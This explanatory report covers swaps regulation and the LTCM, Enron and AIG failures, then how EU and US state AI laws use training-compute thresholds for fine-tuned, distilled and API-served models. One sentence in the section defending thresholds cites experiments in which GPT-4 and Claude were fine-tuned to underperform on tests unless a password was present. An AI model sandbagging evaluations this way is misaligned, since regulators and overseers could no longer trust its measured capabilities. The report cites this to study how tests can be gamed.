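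The contracts in this example are credit default swaps, in which one side pays a regular fee and the other promises to cover the loss if a particular borrower defaults. They work like insurance, except that the buyer does not have to own the debt. Dealers introduced them in 1994. One estimate puts the market at $180 billion in 1998. The first BIS figures, for the end of 2004, show $6 trillion, and by mid-2008 the total had reached $57 trillion.

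The notional amount is less misleading for credit default swaps than for interest-rate swaps, because it is the most the seller might have to pay. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008, firms that had sold protection on its debt owed more than 91 cents per dollar of notional.

### Selling protection for 0.10% a year

Suppose a firm sells five years of protection on $1 billion of debt for 0.10%, or $1 million, a year. It posts no initial margin, the deposit a futures trader makes when opening a position. Investors then worry about the borrower, and the price of the same protection rises to 3% a year.

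Anyone replacing the contract would now pay 2.9 percentage points more each year. Over five years, each extra point costs about 4.5% of the notional amount in today's money. (It is less than 5% because later payments are worth less today, and because they stop if the borrower defaults.) The seller's loss is therefore

2.9 × 4.5% × $1 billion ≈ $130 million

The loss builds up as follows, if the 4.5% figure stays constant. In practice it falls somewhat as default becomes more likely.

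| Price of protection | Seller's loss | Years of income needed to cover it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10% | $0 | 0 |
| 0.50% | $18 million | 18 |
| 1.00% | about $40 million | 40 |
| 3.00% | about $130 million | 130 |

The borrower has not defaulted and may never default. But if the contract requires collateral, the seller has to post $130 million in cash. If the contract does not, the seller keeps its cash, and the buyer bears the risk that the seller will be unable to pay.

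An initial margin of 2%, or $20 million, would have covered far less than this loss. It would have helped mainly by limiting how much protection the firm could sell. With $100 million to spare, the firm could have sold at most $5 billion of protection, whereas without margin it could keep selling for as long as buyers trusted it. Daily valuation would also have shown the loss when it was still $18 million.

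Even daily valuation would not have helped much with a sudden default. On the last working day before Lehman's bankruptcy, insuring $10 million of its debt for a year cost roughly $700,000, but sellers of that insurance ended up owing more than $9 million.

### Long-Term Capital Management, 1998

The hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) lost almost 90% of its capital between January and September 1998. GAO's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) found that the fund held derivatives with a notional amount of about $1.4 trillion, at least $750 billion of it over the counter. LTCM had more than 20,000 open transactions with over 75 firms, and had persuaded some of them not to require initial margin.

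Several agencies had partial information about LTCM. The CFTC received daily reports on the fund's large futures positions, and the SEC received quarterly lists of the shares it held. Bank examiners looked at each bank's largest exposures after deducting collateral, and LTCM was not among them. When the SEC heard in August 1998 that the fund was in trouble, it asked the brokers it supervised about their dealings with hedge funds. Any exposure to LTCM turned out to be in affiliated companies that the SEC did not regulate.

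In March 1998 the CFTC also received the fund's accounts for 1997, which showed about $28 of assets for every dollar of the fund's own money, and more than $1 trillion of derivatives. CFTC staff reviewed over 1,000 such statements a year and found no breach of the rules in this one. The ratio was not unusual, since Goldman Sachs had 34 to 1 and Merrill Lynch 30 to 1. In any case, the CFTC had no authority to tell a fund that it was taking too much risk.

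Congress did not pass the exclusion until two years later, so it was not the reason. The 1993 exemption probably played some part. Born thought that reporting and disclosure requirements might have prevented some of the difficulties. The GAO mostly blamed the fund's creditors for failing to apply their own standards. It doubted that regulators would have recognised the danger even if they had pooled their information, because they looked at exposures after deducting collateral.

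The collateral protected the creditors fairly well. The GAO reported estimates that LTCM's failure would have cost its 17 largest counterparties $3 billion to $5 billion in total, which would not have bankrupted the major ones. The Federal Reserve was more worried that the counterparties would all sell the same assets at once and that some markets would stop working, which no individual bank had a reason to guard against.

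The GAO suggested that Congress consider letting the SEC and the CFTC regulate the affiliates, including how much capital they held. *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, identified excessive borrowing as the main policy issue but recommended only that the two agencies be able to collect and check more information. Greenspan declined to endorse that recommendation.

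### Enron, 2001

Enron, a Texas energy company, opened a trading website called EnronOnline in November 1999. Enron was the buyer or the seller in every trade on the site, unlike an exchange, which matches buyers with sellers. Enron could see all its customers' orders, while they saw only its prices. Regulators received no routine reports of trades or positions.

The energy provisions of the 2000 Act were partly responsible for that. But the CFTC could still punish manipulation, and did so after the event. In 2003 it accused Enron of manipulating gas prices through the platform on a day in July 2001, and Enron settled for $35 million the following year. The CFTC also alleged that Enron had changed the website in September 2001 to let customers post their own prices. In the agency's view, this turned the platform into a futures exchange, and Enron should have registered it or notified the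 agency.

Enron filed for bankruptcy in December 2001 with reported assets of about $63 billion. The main cause was accounting fraud, which the SEC already had the power to police. Reports of gas trades would not have revealed the debts Enron hid in partnerships, but they might have revealed some of its borrowing. A Senate subcommittee found that Enron had disguised more than $8 billion of loans as commodity trades over several years. A regulator who received reports from every party might have noticed that these trades cancelled each other out.

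### AIG, 2008

The exclusion mattered most in the case of the insurer American International Group (AIG). By June 2008, AIG had sold credit protection on $411 billion of securities backed by pools of loans, according to Stulz. About $55 billion of that was on securities linked to subprime mortgages, which are home loans to borrowers with weak credit. Dealers usually offset the protection they sell by buying the same protection elsewhere, but AIG does not appear to have done so.

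The securities were the safest layer of each pool, and rating agencies had given the subprime-linked ones their top grade of AAA. Historically, fewer than one in a thousand AAA-rated companies had defaulted within five years. But even without a default, AIG had to hand over cash as collateral when the securities lost value or when its own credit rating fell. By August 2008 it had $26.2 billion of unrealised losses on these swaps and had posted $16.5 billion in collateral. After rating agencies downgraded the company, it had to find another $14.5 billion on 16 September, which it could not do without a government rescue. The government eventually committed more than $180 billion.

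The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress set up, found that AIG did not have to set aside reserves for the protection it sold. AIG's own senior managers did not know the terms of the contracts, so it is not surprising that officials elsewhere did not know them either. *Everything You Wanted to Know about Credit Default Swaps* quotes Christopher Cox, then the SEC's chairman, who called the lack of regulation a "regulatory black hole".

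Risk grew unseen partly because the exclusion prevented the CFTC from requiring margin or reports. Insurance Journal (2011) reported that the Inquiry Commission also blamed the exclusion for barring state regulators from supervising the swaps, although they resembled insurance. That may overstate the Act's effect, since it expressly overrode only state laws on gambling and bucket shops.

AIG had a federal supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision, which mainly oversaw savings banks but was also responsible for the AIG subsidiary that sold the swaps. The Inquiry Commission described it as a weak regulator that AIG had chosen for itself. Although the swaps were excluded from regulation, the firm was supervised, and its supervisor did not act in time. Stulz, however, thinks the agency could reasonably have seen little risk in insuring AAA-rated securities.

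Even without better forecasts of house prices, a supervisor with the power to set margin could have made AIG put up money before any of the securities lost value. At the invented rate of 2% used above, AIG would have had to put up about $8 billion, and it would probably have sold much less protection.

### Did the exclusion cause the harm?

The Inquiry Commission's January 2011 report called the 2000 ban on regulating OTC derivatives "a key turning point in the march toward the financial crisis". The six Democratic appointees, including Born, who had lost the argument in 1998, approved the report, and the four Republican appointees voted against it.

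The majority argued that credit default swaps helped the market for risky mortgage securities to grow, because investors could insure what they bought. Banks also used the swaps to build "synthetic" securities, which contained bets on mortgage securities instead of mortgages, so many investors could lose money on the same loans. When the crisis came, nobody could see the millions of contracts that connected large institutions, and the uncertainty made the panic worse.

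The legal scholar Lynn Stout went further in *Derivatives and the Legal Origin of the 2008 Credit Crisis* (2011), arguing that the 2000 Act made purely speculative swaps enforceable and that the resulting speculation led to the crisis. Before the Act, courts had traditionally refused to enforce a private bet on prices unless at least one party was using it to reduce a risk it already had.

The timing only partly supports her argument. Congress had already overridden state gambling laws in 1992 for swaps that the CFTC exempted, so the Act of 2000 made less difference for ordinary interest-rate swaps. Her argument is stronger for credit default swaps. Many of them were based on corporate bonds or other securities, where the CFTC's exemption gave little protection, and most of their growth came after 2000. But they also grew quickly outside the United States, and their growth after the Act does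 not prove that the Act caused it.

*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Keith Hennessey* (2011), which two other Republican commissioners joined, rejected explanations that blamed the 2008 crisis on a single cause, such as unregulated derivatives. Some Republicans on the Inquiry Commission put more of the blame on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored mortgage companies, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Crisis 2008 Democrats vs Republicans* (2011). The majority replied that these companies had contributed but were not a primary cause, because the mortgage securities they issued had largely kept their value.

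Stulz makes the most detailed case in defence of credit default swaps. They stayed fairly easy to trade for the first year of the crisis. When Lehman failed, a central registry held contracts on its debt with a notional amount of $72 billion, but the parties needed to exchange only $5.2 billion and did so smoothly. Lehman and another investment bank, Bear Stearns, failed because investors doubted that their assets covered their debts. By the end of September 2008, AIG had written down its ordinary investments by $32 billion, more than it had lost on the swaps.

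That last comparison is less reassuring than it looks, because collateral calls on its swaps caused AIG to run out of cash on 16 September. Stulz also accepts that a dealer whose contracts offset each other perfectly can still do great damage by failing. Its customers lose their protection when it is hardest to replace, and because they cannot see its positions, they have reason to stop trading with it at the first sign of trouble.

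The evidence that swaps made the crisis worse is fairly strong. Even the Mercatus Center's sceptical *Credit Default Swaps and Regulatory Reform* accepts that some firms' use of credit default swaps increased losses, though it denies that the swaps were a fundamental cause. Gary Gensler, who chaired the CFTC after the crisis, said in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission* (2010) that the crisis had many causes and that derivatives "played a central role".

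Whether the exclusion itself did the damage is harder to establish, because it depends on what regulators would have done with the power they lost. The Inquiry Commission concluded that the Federal Reserve could have set standards for mortgage lending and that the SEC could have required more capital at investment banks, but neither did. The CFTC might have been equally passive, especially as Born's successor had supported the exclusion. The exclusion probably made it easier for AIG to take on its position and made the panic harder to contain. It did not create the bad mortgages, and without it there would very likely still have been a serious crisis.

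### The repair of 2010

Congress brought swaps back under regulation with the Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010. The CFTC gained authority over most swaps, and the SEC over those based on individual securities. Dealers had to register, hold capital, follow rules of conduct and report their swaps to data repositories that regulators could consult. Many standardised swaps had to go through clearinghouses and trade on platforms where others could see the prices. In *The CFTC's Role in Financial Stability from Deregulation to Reform*, a paper for the advocacy group Better Markets, Dumas (2025) credits these rules with making a hidden market more transparent but thinks the CFTC has enforced them unevenly.

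The Act kept some exemptions. Companies outside finance do not have to clear swaps that they use to hedge business risks. Congress also allowed the Treasury Secretary to exempt foreign-exchange swaps and forwards, in which the parties actually exchange the currencies. The Treasury granted that exemption in November 2012, arguing that these contracts were mostly short-term and that the parties knew from the start what they would have to pay.

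BIS's *OTC derivatives statistics at end-June 2025* counts $100 trillion of foreign-exchange forwards and swaps that mature within a year. Under the 2012 exemption, dealers do not have to clear these contracts or trade them on a platform, but unlike under the exclusion of 2000, they still have to report them. If the Treasury's judgement is wrong, regulators should at least have the data to discover it.

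### What regulators can see now

The notional amount of all OTC derivatives was $846 trillion in mid-2025, well above its mid-2008 level, while their gross market value was $21.8 trillion, only slightly above its mid-2008 level. At the end of 2025, the notional amount was up 20.7% from a year earlier and the gross market value was up 29.5%, according to ISDA's *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026).

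Regulators now have far more information about who holds these contracts, but they were slow to get it. The SEC's reporting rules for swaps on individual securities took effect only in November 2021, eight months after the private investment firm Archegos collapsed. Archegos had used swaps to build huge positions in a few companies' shares through several banks at once. The banks lost more than $10 billion, about half of it at Credit Suisse. As with LTCM, each bank knew about its own contracts but knew little about the rest.

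Regulators are still changing what data they collect. In June 2026 the SEC and the CFTC jointly asked for comments on their reporting systems (Newsfile, *SEC, CFTC Seek Public Input on Data Reporting Frameworks*, 2026). The following month the CFTC ended some reporting requirements for swaps on physical commodities (Traders Magazine, *CFTC Drops Reporting Requirements for Physical Commodity Swaps*, 2026). Fewer reports need not mean worse supervision. The CFTC had LTCM's accounts six months before the fund nearly failed, but they did not help because nobody there was responsible for judging its risks.

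The definition of a swap is changing too. Prediction markets sell "event contracts", which pay out if something happens, such as a candidate winning an election. Proposed CFTC rules would treat these contracts as swaps but exclude "casino-style" gambling products (Lucy, *CFTC files two 'swap' definition change rules to White House*, 2026). In November 2026, the agency approved a separate reporting system for some event contracts whose traders put up the full amount at stake in advance (Crowdfund Insider, *CFTC Publishes Final Rule Concerning Data Reporting Requirements For Certain Event Contracts*, 2026). These traders cannot run up debts they are unable to pay, which was the danger with AIG.

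## How compute thresholds treat fine-tuned and reused models

The US law of 2000 sorted swaps mainly by who signed them and where they were traded. Recent AI laws identify the most capable models largely by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train them, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A developer can estimate this number without knowing how people will use the model. But after a model goes on sale, the developer or a customer may train it further or use it to teach another model, which makes it less obvious which operations count and who is responsible for the result.

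### Systems and models in the EU

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and general-purpose AI models. A system is a finished product, such as software that ranks job applicants, and the rules for it depend mostly on its intended purpose. A general-purpose model can perform many tasks, and companies build it into systems.

According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 for sensitive uses such as hiring and education, and to August 2028 for safety components in products. But providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025. Only the European Commission enforces those duties, and it has been able to fine providers since August 2026.

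The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) normally count a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. This test is only an indication, and a model trained with 10^24 FLOP is outside the category if all it can do is transcribe speech. Providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

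The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk". The provider of such a model has extra duties to evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure. The provider can argue that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Otherwise, the Act still covers a general-purpose model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP, but its provider has lighter duties.

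### California and New York

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, covers "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. According to Davis Polk's *California Governor Signs Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act*, the count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training in which a model tries a task repeatedly and learns from scores). Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have additional duties.

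New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The legislature originally wanted to cover any model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from such a model, meaning trained on its output. An amendment removed both the cost test and the distillation clause, leaving a definition almost identical to California's (Cooley, *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). It also adopted California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

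| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Model rules in force | In force | Starts 1 January 2027 |
| Compute threshold | 10^23 (indicative) for basic duties, 10^25 for systemic risk | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| Revenue test | None | $500 million, for additional duties | $500 million, for additional duties |
| Developer's own fine-tuning | Counts | Counts | Counts |

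*The Frontier Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), a federal bill that Congress has not passed, used nearly the same definition in its July text.

### The one-third rule

The AI Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of a new one. In July 2025 the European Commission said this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its rough test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

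The Commission set the threshold as a fraction of the original model's training compute because training on the same extra data takes more compute when the model is larger. A fixed number of operations would have covered small changes to large models while missing big changes to small ones. The Commission acknowledged that few modifications were likely to meet the threshold at the time, and described the rule as "primarily forward-looking".

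A new provider's duties normally cover only the modification, such as documenting the added data. But if the original model was already in the systemic-risk class, the modified model is too, and the new provider must also notify the Commission and assess the risks itself. The Commission reasons that the original provider could not reasonably have foreseen the effects of so large a change.

The rule applies only to companies other than the original provider. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), which compares the draft and final guidelines, notes that further training by the original provider never creates a new model, however extensive it is, and instead adds to the existing model's compute.

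The guidelines do not bind the courts. The European Commission's guidelines page still has the version of 18 July 2025, and none of the 2026 amendments Mayer Brown describes changes the one-third test or the 10^25 threshold.

### A customer fine-tunes a model just under the threshold

Suppose a developer trains a model with 200 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, on 7.5 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A common approximation multiplies the two figures by six:

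6 × 200 billion × 7.5 trillion = 9 × 10^24 FLOP

Suppose a developer trains a model using 10% less compute than the EU's systemic-risk threshold, then sells a service that fine-tunes it on the developer's own machines. A typical customer might send 100 million tokens of training data. Fine-tuning on that data adds 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP, or about 0.001% of the original training compute, which has little effect on how any law treats the model.

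A very large customer could add 2 × 10^24 FLOP to the model's training compute, raising the total by 22% to 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) gives an estimate of about $100 million for training with 10^26 FLOP, so at the same rate the added training would cost about $2 million.

If the customer modifies the model, the customer does not become a provider, because 22% is less than a third. The developer remains responsible for the original model, which is still under 10^25 FLOP, so nobody has systemic-risk duties for the new version.

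If the developer counts as the one modifying the model, the fine-tuning is further development of its own model. The total compute then passes 10^25 floating-point operations, and the developer must notify the European Commission. The Commission says control of the model's weights (its trained parameters) may be an important factor in deciding who is modifying it, and gives fine-tuning through an API as an example. In a paid service the developer normally keeps the weights, so it probably counts as the one modifying the model. But the Commission decides case by case, and a recital in the Act refers to computing that enhances a model "prior to deployment", so the developer could argue that a customer's later fine-tuning does not count.

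The Commission replaces the one-third test with a fixed amount if the customer does not know how much compute went into the original model and cannot estimate it. For a model outside the systemic-risk class, the amount is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The customer's job is 60 times larger, so the customer becomes a provider after all. The Commission also counts the training behind any weights that a new model starts from. The customer's model would therefore be above 10^25 FLOP and presumed to pose systemic risk, although the customer could not calculate the total. The developer could change this outcome by disclosing how much compute went into the original model.

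The gap is fairly narrow when the customer modifies the model and knows how much compute was used to train the original. If the original compute is B, the customer can add up to B/3 without becoming a provider, for a total of 4B/3. This total exceeds 10^25 FLOP only if B is more than 7.5 × 10^24. A model that starts just under 10^25 FLOP can reach about 1.33 × 10^25 in one modification, which is the largest total that could avoid the threshold in a single step.

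### The same case under US state law

In California and New York, the threshold is 10^26 operations. If the original model took 9 × 10^25 operations to train and a customer's fine-tuning adds 2 × 10^25, the total of 1.1 × 10^26 is above the threshold.

California's definition of a "frontier developer", as Counsel Stack reproduces it, requires that the person has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to pass the threshold of 10^26 operations. New York's definition, as quoted in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, counts fine-tuning that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". If a customer fine-tunes a model on the developer's machines and counts as the one applying the fine-tuning, neither company has used 10^26 operations, and the new model seems to have no frontier developer. If the developer counts as applying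 it because the job runs on its machines, the developer has passed the threshold.

Neither definition mentions fine-tuning services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models, including through an API, are not frontier developers in New York. This exclusion clearly covers an ordinary API customer, but it is less clear whether it covers one that supplies more than a trillion tokens of training data.

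Fine-tuned models may still come under other rules. A bank that fine-tunes a model and uses it to screen job applicants in the EU could be the provider of a high-risk system, regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning took. But the duties on such providers do not begin until December 2027, and they apply only to particular uses, so they would do little about a model that had become better at, say, writing malicious software.

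### The "covered model derivative"

California nearly adopted a different approach in 2024. SB 1047, which the legislature passed and the governor vetoed, would have applied to "covered models" trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, the bill's "covered model derivative" category included unmodified copies of a covered model, copies combined with other software, copies changed after training by means other than fine-tuning, and copies fine-tuned with less than 3 × 10^25 operations. Fine-tuning a covered model with more than that, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model.

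The original developer's duty to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm extended to derivatives, so it could not disclaim responsibility for a dangerous version of its model merely because a customer had supplied the data. But a customer that did enough training to create a new covered model took on a developer's duties.

For a model trained with just over 10^26 operations, the threshold of 3 × 10^25 was about 30% of the original compute, close to the Commission's one-third threshold. Because it was a fixed amount, customers of larger models would have become responsible at a smaller share of the original compute, only 3% for a model trained with 10^27 operations.

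The derivative category would not have helped in the case above, because it applied only to copies of models that were already covered, and the original model was not. Pistillo and Villalobos conclude that fine-tuning such a model would apparently not have counted, even if it took total compute past 10^26 operations.

| Who answers for the new version as a model above the threshold? | If the customer is the modifier | If the developer is the modifier |
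|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nobody, unless the customer cannot find out the original compute | Developer |
| California and New York | Apparently nobody | Developer |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Apparently nobody | Apparently nobody |

SB 1047 would have addressed small changes to a model already above the threshold more clearly than the current state laws do. The EU guidelines reach a similar result indirectly. The Commission says an original provider cannot foresee the effects of modifications that use more than a third of the original compute, which suggests it expects providers to consider smaller modifications in their own risk assessments.

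### Four routes below a threshold

Pistillo and Villalobos describe four ways to make a more capable model without crossing a compute threshold. They discuss the EU AI Act, California's SB 1047 and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order required reports on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

**Fine-tuning.** Developers usually spend less than 1% of the original training cost on fine-tuning, and sometimes less than 0.01%. Counting every such job would be impractical, since one popular website alone lists more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models. Pistillo and Villalobos therefore looked for the smallest amount of extra training that makes a detectable difference to a model's general ability. They used data from a 2022 DeepMind paper on how a language model's prediction error falls as compute grows.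 The error varies by about 1% between otherwise similar models, so an improvement has to be about 2% to be statistically convincing. In their formula, that takes

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

times the original compute, an increase of 14.4%. They suggest counting fine-tuning towards a threshold once it passes 15% of the original compute, whether in one job or several. The same formula gives an improvement of about 4% for the Commission's one-third rule, so the Commission tolerates changes roughly twice as large as the smallest detectable one.

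In distillation, a "student" model trains on answers produced by a "teacher" model. Two related techniques use previously trained agents to speed up reinforcement learning. In one experiment, an agent with teachers matched one trained from scratch in 9.58 times fewer steps. In another line of work, developers reduced compute by a factor of 10 to 15 when matching an earlier model and 2 to 5 when surpassing it. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a reduction of up to a factor of ten. A developer could also train a teacher above the threshold, never release it, and sell only the student.

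Two remedies have been proposed for distilled models. A law could cover every student model whose teacher model was above the compute threshold, as New York's original distillation clause would have done. Or it could set a threshold one-tenth as high for distilled models, which would be 10^24 FLOP in the EU.

In model expansion, a developer adds untrained parameters to a small trained model and then trains the enlarged model. In published experiments, this took 20% to 76% less compute than training from scratch. Pistillo and Villalobos suggest halving the threshold for expanded models, or cutting it to a fifth to be cautious.

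A model can also perform better if it uses more compute on each request, for example by writing many answers and choosing the best. Using 100 to 1,000 times more compute per request can improve performance as much as using about 100 times more compute in training. For mathematics and coding, using 100,000 to a million times more per request can match the gain from 1,000 to 10,000 times more in training. The proposed remedy is to convert the extra compute into its training equivalent and add that to the model's total. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that used 1,000 times the normal amount per request would count as 10^26 FLOP.

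The figures for the four routes are rough. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge that most come from experiments that were not designed to measure compute savings. Several concern small language models such as BERT and GPT-2, which are far below any threshold. The evidence on distillation also mixes model size with training compute. A student model 7.5 times smaller than its teacher does not necessarily take 7.5 times less compute to train, because the developer may train it on more data. Nobody has shown that the savings multiply when a developer combines several techniques.

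The remedy for compute spent when a model is used looks the hardest to enforce, because the amount can change with every request and a customer can often choose it. A provider might go from under the threshold to over it within a day. Pistillo and Villalobos note that cost limits how much developers can rely on this kind of compute, since they pay for training once but pay again for every answer.

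### What the newer rules and models changed

The Commission's guidelines, published several months after Pistillo and Villalobos wrote, partly close the expansion route, in which a provider starts from a small trained model and leaves the earlier training out of its compute count. The provider must now include the compute used to produce any existing weights that it builds into a model.

They leave distillation largely open. The European Commission counts the computing a teacher uses to generate private training data, including answers that the developer throws away, but does not count the computing used to train the teacher. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters took 10^26 FLOP to train, and it writes a trillion tokens for a student with 50 billion parameters. Generating text takes about a third as much computing per token as training on it, so the count is:

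- Generating the data: 2 × 500 billion × 1 trillion = 10^24 FLOP
- Training the student: 6 × 50 billion × 1 trillion = 3 × 10^23 FLOP

The student model's total is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about an eighth of the EU threshold, although its abilities come partly from a model at ten times the threshold.

A company that distils its own model may find it harder to stay under a compute threshold. The Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after the main training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, and mentions distillation as a reason it is hard to tell where one model ends. The Commission could argue that teacher and student are one model, but that is hard to reconcile with leaving the teacher's training out of the compute count.

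Reinforcement learning is a bigger challenge to the idea that only large modifications matter. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which it had made by applying reinforcement learning to an earlier model, V3. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula above gives about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, compared with about $5.6 million for V3's final training. An experimental version, made from V3 with reinforcement learning alone, improved from 15.6% to 71% on a US mathematics competition.

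The extra training cost about 5% as much as the original training. That is well below both the Commission's threshold of one third and the 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos propose. Their formula measures how well a model predicts text in general, and reasoning can apparently improve a lot while that measure hardly changes. If a customer had bought the same training from V3's developer, neither rule would have made the customer responsible for the result.

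DeepSeek also distilled R1 by fine-tuning smaller models on about 800,000 examples, most of them from R1. One of these models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on the same competition. R1 and the distilled models also write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, which uses more compute per request. So one family of models combined three of the four routes within months of the warning about them.

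The laws count the compute used for reinforcement learning. SB 53 names it, and the Commission's instruction to include discarded samples suggests that a model's failed attempts during training count too. But even a small amount of added compute can have a large effect.

### The case for keeping the thresholds

Wang and colleagues regard compute as a poor proxy for harm, and the European Commission calls it imperfect. The case for using it is practical, since it combines the size of a model and the amount of training data in one number. Providers can estimate that number from the model's design or from the number of chips and the hours they ran, and their estimates need to be accurate only to within 30%.

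Compute is also known early, before there is a model whose abilities can be tested. Developers book chips long before a large training run, so they can tell in advance whether they will cross a threshold, and the Commission expects them to notify it within two weeks of knowing that they will.

Tests may be no harder to game than compute thresholds. Yew and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4 and Claude to underperform on a test unless the prompt contained a password. A company could also choose the benchmarks on which its model looks weakest. An early draft of SB 1047 would have covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. That would have included efficient models and many distilled ones, but developers would have had to predict performance before training began.

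The practical defence of a compute threshold is strongest where the threshold is only a first filter. In the EU, the Commission can designate a model like R1 if it is capable enough, and the provider of a large but unremarkable model can ask for it to be removed from the class. California's and New York's definitions have no similar way to add or remove models, so the threshold alone determines which models are covered until someone changes it. The federal bill's July definition relied on the same threshold.

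The remedies that Pistillo and Villalobos propose would also make the filter less selective. They counted fewer than 40 organisations with models above 10^24 FLOP at the end of 2024, and thought regulators could cope with that many. But they noted that distillation is cheap, and that a team of six developed one of their examples. A rule that covered every student of a large teacher would soon apply to universities and small companies, most of whose models are harmless. A rule that covered only students whose measured abilities came close to the teacher's might work better.

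### Has anyone stayed under on purpose?

In their 2025 paper, Yew and colleagues call the practice "FLOP-gaming". Besides distillation, they suggest that a developer could spread training across many devices owned by different people, so that nobody could easily add up the operations. A customer could also use written instructions instead of fine-tuning and argue that it had not modified the model. These are predictions, like the "human veneer", and they do not name a developer that kept a model below 10^25 operations to escape its duties.

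DeepSeek is not good evidence that companies use distillation or expansion to avoid regulation. Compute is expensive, and US export controls had made the best chips hard for Chinese companies to obtain, so DeepSeek had ample reason to economise even without any AI law. Most other possible examples have the same problem, because both techniques save money whether or not they also avoid regulation.

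Tax economists look for avoidance by checking whether reported incomes bunch just below a threshold. A similar check might work for the 10^25 FLOP compute threshold. If an unusual number of models were trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and very few with 1.1 × 10^25, cost alone would be hard pressed to explain the gap. But many developers do not publish their compute, and a 30% error in an estimate is enough to put a model near the threshold on the wrong side of it.

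## Models reached through an API or used only inside the company

A compute threshold determines which models the EU's stricter rules cover, but most of those rules do not begin to apply when training ends. The AI Act grew out of EU product safety law, under which a manufacturer's duties usually begin when a product is first supplied. A toymaker can keep a dangerous prototype in its workshop for years without breaking toy safety rules, and the prototype poses little risk to the public while it stays there. AI models fit this scheme less well because customers can use a model without receiving a copy, and a developer can use its own model internally without having any customers.

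### Placing on the market and putting into service

The AI Act relies on two events. "Placing on the market" means making a system or model available on the EU market for the first time. This must be part of a commercial activity, but it can be free. "Putting into service" means supplying a system for first use in the EU, either to a deployer (the organisation that will use it) or for the supplier's own use. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, notes that the Act's scope clause applies "putting into service" only to systems. A general-purpose model comes under the Act when its provider places it on the market.

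Recital 97 of the Act lists APIs alongside software libraries, direct downloads and physical copies as ways of placing a general-purpose model on the market. The recitals explain how to read the Act's articles. Because API customers receive answers rather than a copy of the model, a developer could otherwise argue that it had supplied only a service and kept the model to itself. The Act applies to providers wherever they are established, even if their servers are in Texas.

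API access is therefore not a gap in EU law. Its drafters foresaw it, which nobody had done for swaps in 1974.

### One model, four channels

Suppose a US developer has a general-purpose model above the threshold for systemic risk, and consider four ways of using it.

If the developer publishes the weights for download in the EU, it has placed the model on the market and has all the duties of a systemic-risk provider. The Act waives some documentation duties for open-source models, but not for models with systemic risk. A regulator, like anyone else, can download the weights and test them. However, neither the regulator nor the developer can see who is running copies, and a withdrawal order would not delete those copies.

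A developer that offers its model through an API has the same duties but much more control, because it can watch requests and cut off customers. A regulator that signs up as a customer sees only the model's answers and has to ask the developer for anything else. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said that from August 2026 information requests "and, where necessary, access to models will become mandatory", according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*.

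Suppose a small company uses the API to build an app that ranks job applicants, and sells the app to a supermarket chain. The developer is still responsible for the model. The small company is the provider of the app, which is a high-risk system, and the supermarket is its deployer. The small company doesn't know how the developer trained the model, and the developer doesn't know what the app is for. The Act addresses this through documentation. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* describes a pipeline in which the developer tests the model and documents the results in a form that downstream companies and regulators can use. Regulators' knowledge is divided too, because the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the model rules, supervises the model while national authorities supervise most apps (Help Net Security, *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models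 under the microscope*, 2026).

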